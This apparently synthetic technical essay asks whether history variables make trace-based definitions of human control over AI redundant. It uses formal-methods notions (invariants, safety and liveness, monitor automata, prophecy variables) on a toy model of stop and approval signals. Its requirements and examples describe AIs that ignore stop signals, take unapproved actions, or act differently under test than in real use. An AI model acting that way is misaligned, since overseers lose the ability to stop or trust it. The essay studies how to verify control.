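# Whether adding history to the state makes trace-based definitions of human control over AI unnecessary

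## States, traces and five requirements of human control

Human control over an AI system is people's power to direct, correct and stop it. To prove that a system is under such control, engineers need an exact definition of control. They can define it by the state of the world at a given moment, for example that the off switch works and somebody is within reach of it. They can define it by the whole course of events, for example that the machine stopped whenever somebody told it to. Or they can compare different possible courses of events, and ask whether the machine would have acted differently if the person had asked for something different.

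One objection is that the definition by state is enough. A state can contain a record of the past, so any condition on a course of events can be turned into a condition on a state with enough memory. The objection matters in practice because conditions on states are usually the easiest to prove. Judging it requires some vocabulary from computer science, where people have used these terms to prove things about programs since at least the 1970s.

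### States, traces and invariants

A state assigns a value to every variable in a model at one moment. *A Science of Concurrent Programs* (Lamport, 2025) introduces the idea with Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor of two positive whole numbers. The algorithm keeps two variables, x and y, and repeatedly subtracts the smaller from the larger until they are equal. If it starts from 12 and 16, it passes through four states: (12, 16), (12, 4), (8, 4) and (4, 4), which gives the answer 4.

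A trace is one whole course of events, written as a sequence of states. The four states above, in that order, are a trace. Other authors call it a run, an execution, a behavior or a trajectory. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) treats every trace as infinite, so if a program halts, its last state repeats forever. This convention gives a word like "eventually" a clear meaning, since there is always a later moment.

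Most programs have many possible traces, because users do different things and parts fail at different times. Modelers usually let the input be any value the user might supply, as Lamport describes, instead of trying to predict what the user will do. Each choice leads to its own trace. In this vocabulary, a system is the set of all its traces. For an AI, that means every trace that the AI's policy (the rule by which it picks its actions) and a model of the world can produce together.

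A trace property is a condition that each trace meets or fails by itself. Mathematically, it is the set P of acceptable traces, and a system T has the property when all its traces are in P (T ⊆ P). The definition has changed little over the years, and *Flavors of Quantifiers in Hyperlogics* (2025) uses the same subset test. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a security rule that forbids a program from writing to the network after reading from a file. A trace breaks the rule if it has a file read at some step i and a network write at some later step j. An inspector can apply the rule to a single trace but has to look at more than one of its states, because a network write is forbidden only if a file read came before it.

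An invariant is a condition on single states that holds in every state the system can reach. In Euclid's algorithm, the greatest common divisor of x and y is 4 in all four states. This explains why the final answer is right, because the algorithm stops only when x and y are equal, and the greatest common divisor of a number and itself is that number. Proving an invariant can take as few as two checks, that the condition holds at the start and that each possible step preserves it, so nobody has to examine a whole trace. Sometimes the condition one wants to prove fails the second check, and one then needs a stronger condition that passes and implies the original. Lamport notes that such a condition always exists, though finding it takes practice.

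Every invariant is also a trace property, since a trace can be counted as acceptable when all its states are acceptable. The objection needs the converse, that every trace property is also an invariant, and the way programs work gives it some support. An algorithm's next step depends on its current state, not on how it got there. Where this seems false, the modeler has left something out of the state. For instance, when Lamport splits one step of a small program into two, he adds a variable that records which instruction comes next.

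A state can determine what a system will do next without determining what it did before. Euclid's algorithm reaches (4, 4) from (12, 16) and also from (4, 8). The final state shows that the algorithm will now stop, but not where it began, and a requirement about control may well depend on such facts about the past.

### The guaranteed-safe AI framework

These notions enter AI safety most directly through the guaranteed-safe AI framework, which Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024. The framework aims to provide quantitative guarantees, backed by proof, for AI systems that are highly autonomous or generally intelligent, and for those used in safety-critical settings. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects the world outside it, and a safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies an auditable proof that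 the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model. Even a flawless proof guarantees little about the world if the world model is poor.

In the technical appendix the world model is a function. It takes a state s and an action a, and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next, where "what comes next" is a pair: the next state and the observation that the AI receives. With S for the states, O for the observations and Δ for "probability distributions over", one can write

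W(s, a) ⊆ Δ(S × O).

The AI sees only the observation, which may leave out much of the state. The function returns a set of distributions because a modeler often cannot assign a single probability to an event, such as the operator pressing stop in the next minute. The model can allow any probability from 0 to 1 for that event, which is close to the free user input of ordinary program models.

The function takes only the present state and the present action, so anything about the past that affects what happens next must already be included in the state. The framework therefore assumes that the world is independent of history in the same way as Euclid's algorithm.

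The specification has a different form. It takes a policy π and a world model W together, and returns a score between 0 and 1:

φ(π, W) ∈ [0, 1].

A policy and a world model together determine the possible traces and what is known of their probabilities, and the score can depend on any of this. One specification might give 1 if the AI can reach no forbidden state and 0 otherwise, which is an invariant. Another might give the lowest probability, over all the distributions the model allows, that the AI obeys every order to stop, which is a score for a trace property. A third might give 1 only if the AI acts the same way under test as in real use. This is a hyperproperty, a condition on a whole set of traces, because it compares one trace with another. Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly allow hyperproperties.

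The framework allows conditions on more than states, so an engineer who writes only state conditions does so by choice, probably because they are easier to verify. The objection must therefore be that the engineer loses nothing by this choice.

### A model with eighteen states

A very small model is enough to test this. Each state records three things: a signal from the human (none, approve or stop), an action of the AI (idle, minor or major), and a circumstance that the human does not set (test or real use). That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 states. At each step the human gives a signal, the AI responds with an action, and the circumstance may change. The model specifies which traces are possible, but not their probabilities.

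In the simplest version of the model, any signal and either circumstance can come next, regardless of what came before. The first five steps can then go in 18⁵ = 1,889,568 ways. A deterministic AI picks one action for each situation, which reduces the number to 6⁵ = 7,776. These 7,776 sequences are the beginnings of the traces in the AI's system, and that system either meets a requirement of control or fails it.

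A condition on single states specifies which of the eighteen states to allow, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible conditions. Some are sensible safety rules. For example, "No major action while the human is signaling stop" forbids two states, one in test and one in real use, and enforcing it requires no memory. The following five requirements are of a different kind.

- R1: Each major action uses up an approval given at an earlier step.
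- R2: Every stop signal is eventually followed by idling.
- R3: At every moment the human can still bring the AI to idle, whatever it does.
- R4: The AI's actions depend only on the human's signals, not on the circumstance.
- R5: For every trace there is another with the same circumstances in which the human signals otherwise and the AI acts otherwise.

R1 is a rule of bookkeeping. At every step, the number of major actions so far, including any at that step, must not exceed the number of approvals at earlier steps. Approvals keep until the AI uses them, and a stop signal does not cancel them (a stricter rule might say that it does). Two traces, both in real use throughout, show why the eighteen states as they stand cannot express this:

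| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Every later step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A | approve, idle | none, major | none, idle |
| Trace B | none, idle | none, major | none, idle |

Trace A meets R1 and trace B breaks it. Yet every state in B also occurs in A, so any condition that holds in every state of A also holds in every state of B. The same problem arises when the human is free to signal anything. Suppose one AI idles whenever there is a signal, and on silent steps takes a major action if it has an unused approval. A second AI also idles whenever there is a signal, but takes a major action on every second silent step, whether or not it has approval. Both can reach exactly the same eight states, but only the first meets R1.

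R2 requires something to happen rather than forbidding something, which computer scientists call a liveness property. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, gives a formula of the same shape, G(a → F b), where G means "at every step" and F means "at this step or some later one". The guaranteed-service rule in Clarkson and Schneider is slightly stricter, since the response has to come after the request. R2 is strict in the same way, so the AI must idle at some step after the stop signal. This is still a weak requirement because it sets no deadline. An AI may continue taking major actions for a million steps, idle for one step, and resume. No operator would be content with that, but deadlines raise a separate issue, and R2 is useful because it leaves them out.

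R3 is about what the human is able to do, which may never show in what anyone actually does. An AI that has idled every time somebody asked may have done so only because its policy happened to be cooperative. Conversely, a trace on which the AI never idles is no evidence against R3 if the human never tried to stop it. Whether R3 holds depends on which actions the world model allows after each signal. In the simplest version of the eighteen-state model, any action can follow any signal, so no signal forces any particular action and R3 fails. If the model instead includes a cut-off that leaves idling as the only possible action after two stop signals in a row, R3 holds at every moment, even on traces where nobody uses the cut-off.

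A system can violate R4 even if each of its traces, taken alone, is consistent with R4. Suppose the human gives no signal in either of two traces. In one, the AI is under test and idles throughout. In the other, it is in real use and takes minor actions throughout. Either trace could come from a system that meets R4, but no such system could produce both, because the signals are the same and the actions differ. R4 has nearly the same form as observational determinism, a security requirement that Finkbeiner states as a condition on every pair of traces, under which an outside observer must see the same outputs whenever the public inputs agree. In R4, the human's signals correspond to the public inputs and the circumstance corresponds to the secret. On this reading, an AI that chooses between idling and a minor action by tossing a coin also fails R4, even if the coin has nothing to do with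 the circumstance.

R5 requires that the human's signals make some difference to what the AI does. Consider an AI that idles forever, whatever anyone tells it. It never takes a major action, it idles after every stop signal, and it behaves identically in test and in real use, so it meets R1, R2 and R4. But it fails R5, and most people would hesitate to say that a human controls it. Like noninterference, the confidentiality rule that Clarkson and Schneider discuss, R5 requires a system that contains one trace to contain another as well. In noninterference the second trace has to show that secret activity makes no visible difference, whereas in R5 it has to show that the human's signals do make a difference. R5 does not require the AI to obey those signals. An AI that takes a major action on every stop signal and idles otherwise would satisfy it.

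An engineer may extend the eighteen states with whatever variables seem useful, such as a counter, a timer or a log of everything that has happened so far. Which of R1 to R5 can the engineer then restate as a condition on states?

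## The argument that memory in the state makes trace definitions redundant

For R1, a little memory is enough. The engineer adds a variable that shows whether the AI has an approval it has not yet used, and the rule about approvals becomes a rule about single states. The objection treats this case as typical. In its strongest form it has four premises:

1. Every trace-based definition of control is a trace property, so each course of events meets it or fails it by itself.
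2. Every trace property becomes a condition on states once the state records enough history.
3. The model with the added history behaves as the original did.
4. An engineer who uses the state version loses nothing.

If all four are true, trace-based definitions of control are unnecessary.

Much of this argument is a theorem. Premise 1 is the least mathematical premise because it is about what people want from control. It already looks doubtful for R3, R4 and R5, which concern what the human could do or compare one trace with another. Premise 4 depends partly on how much memory the state version needs. Premises 2 and 3 are mathematical claims, and R1 and R2, both trace properties, are enough to test them.

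### The whole history as state

The bluntest way to give a state enough history is to give it all the history there is. Add a variable h that holds the sequence of states so far, including the present one. At the first step h has one entry, and each later step appends the new state. If the original trace runs s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, the enlarged trace runs

(s₁, ⟨s₁⟩), (s₂, ⟨s₁, s₂⟩), (s₃, ⟨s₁, s₂, s₃⟩), ...

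Any question about the past can now be answered from the present state. R1, for example, compares the number of major actions with the number of earlier approvals, and h contains both. The comparison is therefore a condition on the value of h in a single state, and R1 holds if and only if every reachable state of the enlarged model meets that condition.

Variables like h are called history variables, or sometimes ghost variables. Lamport and Merz (2017) illustrate them in *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+* with a server that receives whole numbers one at a time and reports whether each is the largest so far, the smallest so far, both or neither. The server needs to store only the smallest and largest numbers it has received. After receiving 3, 9 and 5, it holds 3 and 9, and nobody could tell from those whether it ever received a 5. A history variable that records every input keeps that information,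 although the server doesn't need it to produce its replies.

In 1988 Abadi and Lamport used the full history to prove a more general result in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*. It applies to safety properties, which are trace properties whose every violation is already visible in a finite beginning of the trace. For any safety property, they build a machine in which each state pairs a present state with the history that led to it, and they allow only histories that are the beginning of some acceptable trace. The machine starts with a history of length one and adds one entry at each step. If we ignore the histories, the machine's runs are exactly the acceptable traces.

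Many rules need far less than the full history. Clarkson and Schneider give an access-control rule that compares the rights an operation requires with the permissions in force one state earlier, so the state only has to store the previous permissions. For rules that look back a fixed number of steps, Mann, Irfan and colleagues (2021), in *Counterexample-Guided Prophecy for Model Checking Modulo the Theory of Arrays*, add a chain of n variables. At every step, each variable takes the value that the one before it held, so the last holds the value from n steps ago. R1 does not fit this pattern, because an approval may wait for any length of time before the AI uses it, but it does not need a full log either.

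### A monitor for R1

A monitor automaton is a machine that reads a trace step by step and stores only what it needs to check the trace. In a simplified R1, the AI can hold only one approval at a time, so a second approval adds nothing while the first is unused. Three modes are then enough: *locked*, when there is no unused approval; *unlocked*, when there is one; and *violated*, which the monitor enters permanently if the AI takes a major action without an approval.

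The monitor starts in *locked*, before the first step. It then reads the signal and the action at each step and changes mode as follows ("no approval" covers both silence and a stop signal, and the circumstance makes no difference):

| Mode before the step | Idle or minor, no approval | Idle or minor, approval | Major, no approval | Major, approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| locked | locked | unlocked | violated | violated |
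| unlocked | unlocked | unlocked | locked | unlocked |
| violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |

In the last column, a major action from *locked* leads to *violated* even if the human approves at the same step, because R1 requires an approval at an earlier step. From *unlocked*, a major action uses up the old approval and the new one replaces it, so the mode stays *unlocked*.

Running the monitor alongside the original model gives a product model. Each of its states consists of one of the eighteen original states and the monitor's mode after reading it, which makes at most 18 × 3 = 54 product states. Here are the two traces from the previous section again, with the mode added:

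| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Every later step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A | approve, idle: unlocked | none, major: locked | none, idle: locked |
| Trace B | none, idle: locked | none, major: violated | none, idle: violated |

In the product model, trace B has a state at step 2 that never occurs in trace A, and the requirement becomes the invariant

mode ≠ violated.

This forbids 18 of the 54 product states, one for each original state. Some of the 54 can never occur. For example, an approval never leaves the monitor in *locked*. If signals and actions are unrestricted, 44 can occur, and 26 of those are acceptable.

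The simplified rule is stricter than R1, which lets approvals accumulate. If the human approves twice in a row and the AI then takes two major actions, R1 permits both, but the three-mode monitor goes to *violated* at the second. The compliant AI from the previous section would take both actions, because it takes a major action on any silent step if it has an unused approval. Replacing *locked* and *unlocked* with a count of unused approvals gives R1 itself. Each approval adds one to the count and each major action subtracts one, except that a major action when the count is zero leads to *violated*. The invariant is the same as before, but the product model now has infinitely many states unless there is a limit on how many approvals can accumulate.

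### Why the two versions agree

Premise 2 is true for safety properties, and R1 is one. Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, informally describe a safety property as one that rules out some "bad thing". Formally, P is a safety property if every infinite trace outside P has a finite beginning m such that every infinite trace starting with m is also outside P. The bad thing must therefore happen within a finite time, and nothing afterwards can remedy it. The first two steps of trace B are such a beginning for R1.

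A finite history is *open* for a safety property P if at least one of its infinite continuations is in P. The claim is that, for any safety property P, a system T has P if and only if the history h recorded in each reachable state of the model with full history is open.

- Suppose T has P. Any history that the enlarged model reaches is the beginning of some trace t of T. Since t is in P, the history has a continuation in P, so it is open.
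- Suppose T does not have P. Then some trace t of T is outside P. Because P is a safety property, t has a finite beginning m with no continuation in P. When the enlarged model follows t, it reaches a state in which h is m, and m is not open. So the invariant fails.

This proves that a system satisfies the trace property exactly when it satisfies the state condition. The proof also works for a monitor that enters *violated* as soon as the history is no longer open. The monitors above do this, since any history without an unapproved major action can continue with the AI idling forever.

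Only the second half of the proof uses the assumption that P is a safety property. If P is any other trace property, every system that satisfies P still meets the state condition, but a system that violates P may meet it too.

The state version also makes the proof easier, which is the best practical reason for accepting the objection. Alpern and Schneider show that an invariance argument is always enough to prove a safety property that their automata can specify. For example, suppose an AI keeps its own permit. An approval sets the permit, a major action clears it unless a new approval arrives at the same step, and the AI takes a major action only if the permit was already set. The engineer wants to show that this AI never puts the three-mode monitor into *violated*.

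The condition "mode ≠ violated" holds at the start, but it fails the check that every step preserves it. It allows a state where the permit is set and the mode is *locked*, and a major action from that state would be a violation. So the engineer strengthens the condition to "mode ≠ violated, and if the permit is set, the mode is *unlocked*". This holds at the start, when the permit is clear. Every step also preserves it, because an approval sets the permit and unlocks the monitor together, and a major action without a new approval clears the permit and locks the monitor.

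### Memory that does not interfere

According to premise 3, adding the history variable h does not change what the system does. If it did, a proof about the enlarged model could not be relied on for the original. Lamport and Merz give a rule for adding h that guarantees the premise holds. A specification in their language has a condition on the initial state and a list of possible actions. The engineer adds an equation to the initial condition that fixes the first value of h, and an equation to each action that defines h′, the value of h after the step. The definition of h′ may use the old and new values of the original variables and the old value of h. Everything else stays the same, so h never affects which actions are possible or what they do to the other variables. Lamport and Merz state as a theorem that the new specification, with h hidden, is equivalent to the old one. An engineer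 can check the theorem's conditions by reading the formulas, without analyzing how the system behaves.

The R1 monitor satisfies the rule because the table gives each new mode as a function of the old mode and the new state. Lamport and Merz mention requirements of this kind. They write that if one kind of action has to occur before another, a history variable that records when actions have occurred lets the engineer state the requirement as an invariant. However, their language allows every variable to stay unchanged for any number of steps, and h then stays unchanged too. A modeler who wants to count two identical major actions in a row separately therefore needs something that changes at every step, such as a clock.

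Other work supports the same premise. Abadi and Lamport require every step of the enlarged machine to match a step of the original or leave the original variables unchanged. They also require that the enlarged machine, from any of its states, can match every step open to the original. They prove that the two machines then have the same visible behavior. For their chains of delayed values, Mann and colleagues state the consequence most relevant here, that the original system satisfies a property if and only if the extended one does. Rinard (2026), in *Program Analysis with Prophecy and History Variables in the Nexis Compiler*, states the two directions as separate theorems, called progress and preservation, for programs in a small language. His compiler generates the proofs, and the proof checker Lean verifies them.

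In the guaranteed-safe AI framework, adding the history h to the world model is straightforward. The modeler attaches to each possible next state the history that leads to it, and leaves every probability and observation unchanged. Since the AI sees only the observations, it acts as before.

Premise 3 fails if the AI can read the log h or if the monitor can block. An AI that reads h may act differently because of it, which makes h a working part of the system that somebody has to build and protect, whereas a true history variable exists only in the proof. Blocking is a risk because the automata in Alpern and Schneider reject a trace when they reach a state for which they have no transition. If the R1 monitor worked this way and ran in lockstep with the model, the product would get stuck at an unapproved major action. The violating trace would disappear from the product model, and any AI would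 pass. To prevent this, the table has a row for *violated* and an entry in every cell.

With these precautions premise 3 is true of history variables and monitors.

### Where premise 2 fails

R2 requires the AI to idle at some step after every stop signal. Any finite history, however bad, can continue in a way that meets R2 or in a way that breaks it. If the AI idles forever from now on and the human stays silent, the whole trace meets R2. If instead the human signals stop once more and the AI takes minor actions forever, the trace breaks R2. An AI that first idles a million steps after the stop signal and an AI that never idles can produce identical histories until then.

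So no condition on histories captures R2. Suppose some condition C did, so that a trace met R2 if and only if all its finite beginnings met C. Every finite history is the beginning of some trace that meets R2, so every finite history would meet C. Then every trace would meet R2, including one in which the human signals stop and the AI never idles again. Adding more memory cannot help, because h already records everything that has happened.

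Alpern and Schneider call a property a liveness property if every finite history has a continuation that satisfies it, and R2 fits this definition. Abadi and Lamport reach the same limit by analyzing state machines. A state machine can produce an infinite sequence of states if it can make every move in the sequence, so if every finite beginning is possible, the whole sequence is too. The set of complete traces that a state machine generates is therefore always a safety property, even if the machine has infinitely many states. Banning some of the states produces a smaller state machine, to which the same result applies.

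Premise 2 is therefore false as worded, but replacing "every trace property" with "every safety property" would make it true. How much this change weakens the argument depends on how often control requirements involve liveness. Alpern and Schneider (1985) proved in *Defining liveness* that every trace property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so adding memory to the state may capture only part of a requirement. Under a stricter rule for stopping, for example, the AI takes no major action after a stop signal until it has idled, and it does eventually idle. The ban on major actions is a safety property, and a state with one extra bit of memory can express it. The requirement to eventually idle is R2 again. An engineer who wrote down only the state condition would approve an AI that responds to every stop signal with minor actions forever.

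### Three ways to repair R2

All three repairs begin with some memory of unanswered stop signals. A *pending flag* is on at a step if the human signaled stop at an earlier step and the AI has not idled since, including at the present step. The flag is an ordinary history variable. It is on now if the AI is not idling and, at the previous step, either the flag was on or the human signaled stop. The one-step delay is needed because a flag that came on together with the signal would never go off for a human who signals stop at every step, even if the AI idled throughout and so met R2.

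With the flag in place, R2 is equivalent to the acceptance condition that the flag is off infinitely often. If a stop signal never gets an answer, the flag is on at every later step. Conversely, if the flag is off only finitely often, it eventually stays on forever, which means that a signal remains unanswered and the AI never idles again.

Alpern and Schneider use Büchi automata throughout, which accept an infinite trace if it visits certain states infinitely often. One of their examples, which has nearly the same form as R2, specifies that a program waiting for exclusive use of a resource always gets its turn. Its automaton needs only one state for waiting and one for not waiting. They also note that mechanical procedures can translate any formula of temporal logic (the language of "always" and "eventually") into a Büchi automaton. Much of the objection therefore stands, since the state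 can hold all the memory and the rest of the trace condition has a single standard form.

But what remains is still a condition on traces. It forbids no state, since the flag may be on at any given moment, and instead restricts how often something happens over an infinite future. Besides an invariant, the proof now needs what Alpern and Schneider call a variant function, a quantity that falls at every step while the flag is on and cannot fall forever. If an AI responds to a stop signal by closing one open task per step and then idling, the number of open tasks plus one would work, provided that the AI opens no new ones. Premise 3 still holds, because Lamport and Merz show that adding a history variable to a specification with liveness conditions produces a specification equivalent to the original, as long as the engineer keeps those conditions unchanged.

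If no record of the past settles R2, one could try adding a record of the future. A prophecy variable holds a prediction about the rest of the trace, and the prediction must turn out right. In a note on *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, Lamport recalls introducing prophecy variables to handle a simple example, found by Jim Saxe, for which history variables were not enough. The difficulty arises when one description of a system makes a choice earlier than another. Abadi and Lamport compare two systems that each display ten arbitrary values. One picks all ten before it displays any, and the other picks each as it displays it. They look the same from outside, but matching them state by state requires knowing the later values in advance.

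For R2, let g be the number of steps until the AI next idles, with g = 0 if it is idling now and g = never if it will not idle again. While g is a positive number the AI does not idle, and g falls by one at each step. After reaching zero, g takes a new guess. The value "never" stays forever, and the AI must not idle while g has it. R2 now looks like an invariant:

if the pending flag is on, then g ≠ never.

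The difficulty is the requirement that the prediction "must turn out right". Rinard and Gadient (2020), in *Dataflow Analysis With Prophecy and History Variables*, explain that a run with a wrong prediction usually gets stuck when the prediction fails a check, and is therefore not counted. Now consider an obedient AI that idles two steps after every stop signal. One run of the enlarged model begins with the wrong guess g = never. The human signals stop, the flag comes on at the next step, and the invariant fails, although the AI is about to idle and the run is about to get stuck. To avoid classifying this AI as disobedient, the engineer must disregard states that lie only on runs that will get stuck. Identifying those states requires looking at what can happen later, which the state version was meant to avoid.

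Removing the value "never" makes things worse, because every guess is then a finite number. If the AI at some point stops idling and never idles again, no guess is correct, so the enlarged model loses that trace. The lost traces include every violation of R2, so an AI that ignored every stop signal would pass. Abadi and Lamport give an example of the same failure, in which a machine counts upwards and may stop at any number or go on forever. They add a variable that guesses how many steps are left, with any whole number allowed, and the run that never stops disappears.

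For this reason they require that each state allow only finitely many guesses. They prove that, under this rule and conditions much like those for history variables, adding a prophecy variable leaves the visible behavior unchanged. But the rule also prevents the variable from capturing R2, because R2 is not a safety property. They show that a state machine's visible behavior is a safety property if each finite stretch of that behavior is compatible with only finitely many sequences of hidden choices.

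Prophecy variables are still useful for proofs of safety. In an example from Mann and colleagues, a system writes only numbers below 200 into an array, and the goal is to prove that every number it reads back is below 200. One proof requires a statement about all positions in the array. With a prophecy variable that holds a guess of the relevant position, made in advance and never changed, a statement about that one position is enough. The original prophecy variables were hard to use. In *Prophecy Made Simple*, Lamport and Merz (2020) say they never managed to apply them to a realistic example, and they propose a simpler kind that predicts which of several actions will come next.

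The remaining repair changes the requirement by adding a deadline, so that the AI must idle within a fixed number of steps, d, of every stop signal. This is a safety property, since any violation is visible d steps after the signal. Clarkson and Schneider similarly observe that limiting the longest response time in each execution gives a safety requirement. The engineer replaces the flag with a timer that counts how many steps in a row the flag would have been on, and the invariant is that the timer stays below d. With d = 3, if the human signals stop at step 1 and the AI takes minor actions at steps 2, 3 and 4, the timer reaches 3 at step 4 and the invariant fails.

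The deadline version is stricter than R2. An AI that idles one step after the first stop signal, two steps after the second, and so on meets R2, but if the human keeps signaling, its delay eventually exceeds any fixed deadline. Few operators would object to excluding such an AI, and the change is an improvement for many purposes. But it also changes what the requirement means, and somebody has to choose d.

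In a given finite model, a suitable deadline can be equivalent to R2. Suppose the AI has no memory beyond the previous state and the flag, and every path through the product model counts as a trace. The flag can be on only when the AI is not idling, so 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 product states have the flag on. If the flag stayed on for thirteen steps in a row, some state would occur twice. The system could then repeat the steps between the two occurrences forever, and R2 would fail. So any such AI that meets R2 must idle within thirteen steps of every stop signal, and R2 is equivalent to a deadline of d = 13.

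The two definitions agree in this model (a fixed-model equivalence), but not in every model. An AI with more internal memory might always spend twenty steps closing its tasks before it idles, which would meet R2 but miss the deadline. Each time the AI or the world model grows, the engineer has to work out d again, and the timer may have to count further.

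## What the added memory costs

Where an engineer can replace a trace property with a state condition, the most obvious drawback is that the model may become too large to manage, because the number of states grows with every value the added memory can take. This counts against premise 4, according to which the engineer loses nothing by making the replacement.

### How many histories a monitor has to tell apart

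Adding the full history to the state enlarges the model the most. The simplest eighteen-state model allows 18¹⁰, or about 3.6 trillion, histories of ten steps. A checker that visits a billion states per second would need about an hour to cover them, but about 400 million years for histories of twenty steps. The product model for the simplified R1 has at most 54 states, however long the AI runs.

Merging histories saves memory. Two histories need different memory values only if some continuation is acceptable after one but not the other. Under the simplified R1, an unused approval from step 2 permits the same future actions as one from step 9. All 3.6 trillion histories therefore fall into three groups, which are the monitor's three modes.

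A small change in a rule's wording can greatly change how many memory values the monitor needs. Suppose approvals expire instead of being used up, so that the AI may take a major action only if the human approved at least once in the last k steps. The monitor then needs a countdown that is set to k at each approval and otherwise falls by one per step until it reaches zero. The countdown has k + 1 possible values and *violated* adds one more, for a total of k + 2, or 22 when k = 20.

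Suppose the human reviews the AI's plans in a queue, and each verdict concerns the action due exactly k steps later. The AI may take a major action only if the human approved it k steps earlier. The monitor must store whether the human approved at each of the last k steps. There are 2ᵏ possible records, or 1,048,576 when k = 20.

No monitor can enforce this rule with fewer than 2ᵏ memory values. Any two different patterns of approval and silence over the first k steps, with the AI idling throughout, differ at some step j, where the human approves in one pattern but not in the other. If both traces then continue with silence and idling until the AI takes a major action at step k + j, only one of them has an approval exactly k steps earlier, so one obeys the rule and the other breaks it. A monitor with the same memory value after both patterns would also have the same value after the identical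 continuation, and would misclassify one of the traces. Each of the 2ᵏ patterns therefore needs its own value.

Tracking several requirements at once can multiply the number of memory states. An AI might need separate approvals for ten kinds of major action, such as payments and deletions, each with its own three-mode monitor. Together the monitors have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations of modes. If the engineer only wants to know whether anything has gone wrong, they can merge all combinations that include a violation into one, which leaves 2¹⁰ + 1 = 1,025. The growth also depends on what the requirements are. *Minimal Büchi Automata for Certain Classes of LTL Formulas* shows that the smallest Büchi automaton for "each of these n events happens at least once" has 2ⁿ states. For "each of these n events happens infinitely often", n + 1 states are enough.

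No finite monitor works for R1 as originally stated, where approvals accumulate. If the human approves at every step while the AI idles, a monitor with finitely many memory values must at some point have the same value after m approvals as after some larger number n. If the AI then takes n major actions without further approval, it has broken R1 in the first case and complied in the second, but the monitor gives the same verdict in both. R1 is still a safety property, but not a regular one. Katoen, in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, calls a safety property *regular* only if a finite automaton can recognize the beginnings that violate it.

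The count of unused approvals can be any whole number, so adding it to the state makes the number of possible states infinite. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) defines monitors whose memory consists of a few such variables, called registers, which the monitor updates by arithmetic. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) mentions earlier work that uses registers for safety properties that are not regular. An invariant can still be proved when the state includes a register, because the proof treats the register's value as an arbitrary number, but a checker that lists states one by one will never finish.

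In a given finite model, the engineer can cap the count of unused approvals. Suppose the AI has no memory beyond the previous state, and every path through the eighteen states is a trace. Then a monitor that ignores approvals beyond the eighteenth unused one gives the right verdict on this AI. If the AI could run the capped count down from 18 to zero and then take one more major action, it would pass through nineteen levels with only eighteen states, so some state would occur at two levels. By repeating the steps between those levels, the AI could use up any number of approvals and break R1 itself. The capped monitor has 20 memory values, so the product has at most 360 states. As with the deadline for R2, the equivalence holds only for a fixed model, because an AI with more internal memory needs a higher cap.

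### From formulas to automata

Engineers usually write a formula and have a program translate it into an automaton, rather than drawing the automaton by hand. The formula is often in linear temporal logic (LTL), which has the operators G and F. The resulting automaton can be *deterministic*, like the monitors so far, which means that the old memory value and the new state determine the new memory value. It can also be *nondeterministic*, which means that they may allow more than one new memory value.

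*One Theorem to Rule Them All* (Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert, 2018) gives translations of both kinds. The basic idea is to store in memory what the rest of the trace must still satisfy. An example is G(stop → F idle), a slightly looser version of R2. While a stop signal is unanswered, the rest of the trace must satisfy both the original formula and F idle. Once the AI idles, the rest of the trace only has to satisfy the original formula.

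What remains is always a combination, using "and" and "or", of parts of the original formula. If there are n such parts, there are at most 2^(2ⁿ) combinations that differ logically, which is about 4.3 billion for n = 5. An automaton that may guess can decide in advance which side of each "or" will come true. It then only has to store a set of parts that must all hold, and there are 2ⁿ sets, or 32 for n = 5. The complete automata are larger, but they grow at comparable rates:

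| Formula of length n | Nondeterministic automaton | Deterministic automaton |
|---|---|---|
| LTL on infinite traces | 2^O(n) | 2^(2^O(n)) |
| LTL on finite traces | 2^O(n) | 2^(2^O(n)) |
| Past-only formulas on finite traces | | 2^O(n) |

O(n) means at most a fixed multiple of n when n is large. The finite-trace figures come from Hausmann, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis*. For infinite traces, no method can avoid the double exponential in every case, because some formulas require deterministic automata that large, as Kupferman and Rosenberg prove in *The Blow-Up in Translating LTL to Deterministic Automata*. Typical formulas need much smaller automata. For finite traces, Hausmann and colleagues report that the worst cases rarely occur and that the deterministic automaton is often smaller than the nondeterministic one.

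Past-only formulas suit requirements like R1. De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti (2022), in *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic*, give the example of an agent that has always paid the fare before getting on the bus:

H(bus → Y(¬bus S fare)).

H means "at every step so far", Y means "at the previous step", and ¬bus S fare means that the agent has paid a fare and not taken the bus since. If we read "bus" as a major action and "fare" as an approval, the formula is the same as the simplified R1.

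Their method adds yes/no variables to the state instead of building an automaton. It needs at most one variable for each Y or S in the formula, once H has been rewritten in terms of S, and it updates each variable from its old value. For example, "no major action since an approval" is true now if the human approves now, or if it was true one step ago and the AI is not taking a major action now. The bus formula needs only two variables. One records whether there is an unused approval, and the other records whether the AI has ever broken the rule.

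The number of variables grows in proportion to the length of the formula, but n yes/no variables have 2ⁿ combinations of values. "Approved exactly twenty steps ago" takes twenty nested Ys, so it needs twenty variables, which have the million memory values calculated above. De Giacomo and colleagues recommend the past-only language whenever a requirement is naturally about the past. With the best known methods, converting a formula between that language and ordinary LTL can make it triply exponentially longer.

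### Why size is no argument for traces

A model checker that receives a trace property usually builds a product model too, so these numbers do little to favor trace-based definitions over the state version. *Synchronous Signal Temporal Logic for Decidable Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes how the model checker SPIN does it. SPIN translates the negation of the formula into a Büchi automaton, combines that with the model, and searches the product for a trace that both accept, which would be a violation. PRISM, a tool for probabilistic models, also analyzes a product, and the size of the automaton has an important effect on efficiency, according to PRISM's *Automata generation* page. Esparza and his co-authors say the size of the product is often the bottleneck of the procedure. Checking R1 therefore takes much the same computation whether it is written as a formula or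 as an invariant.

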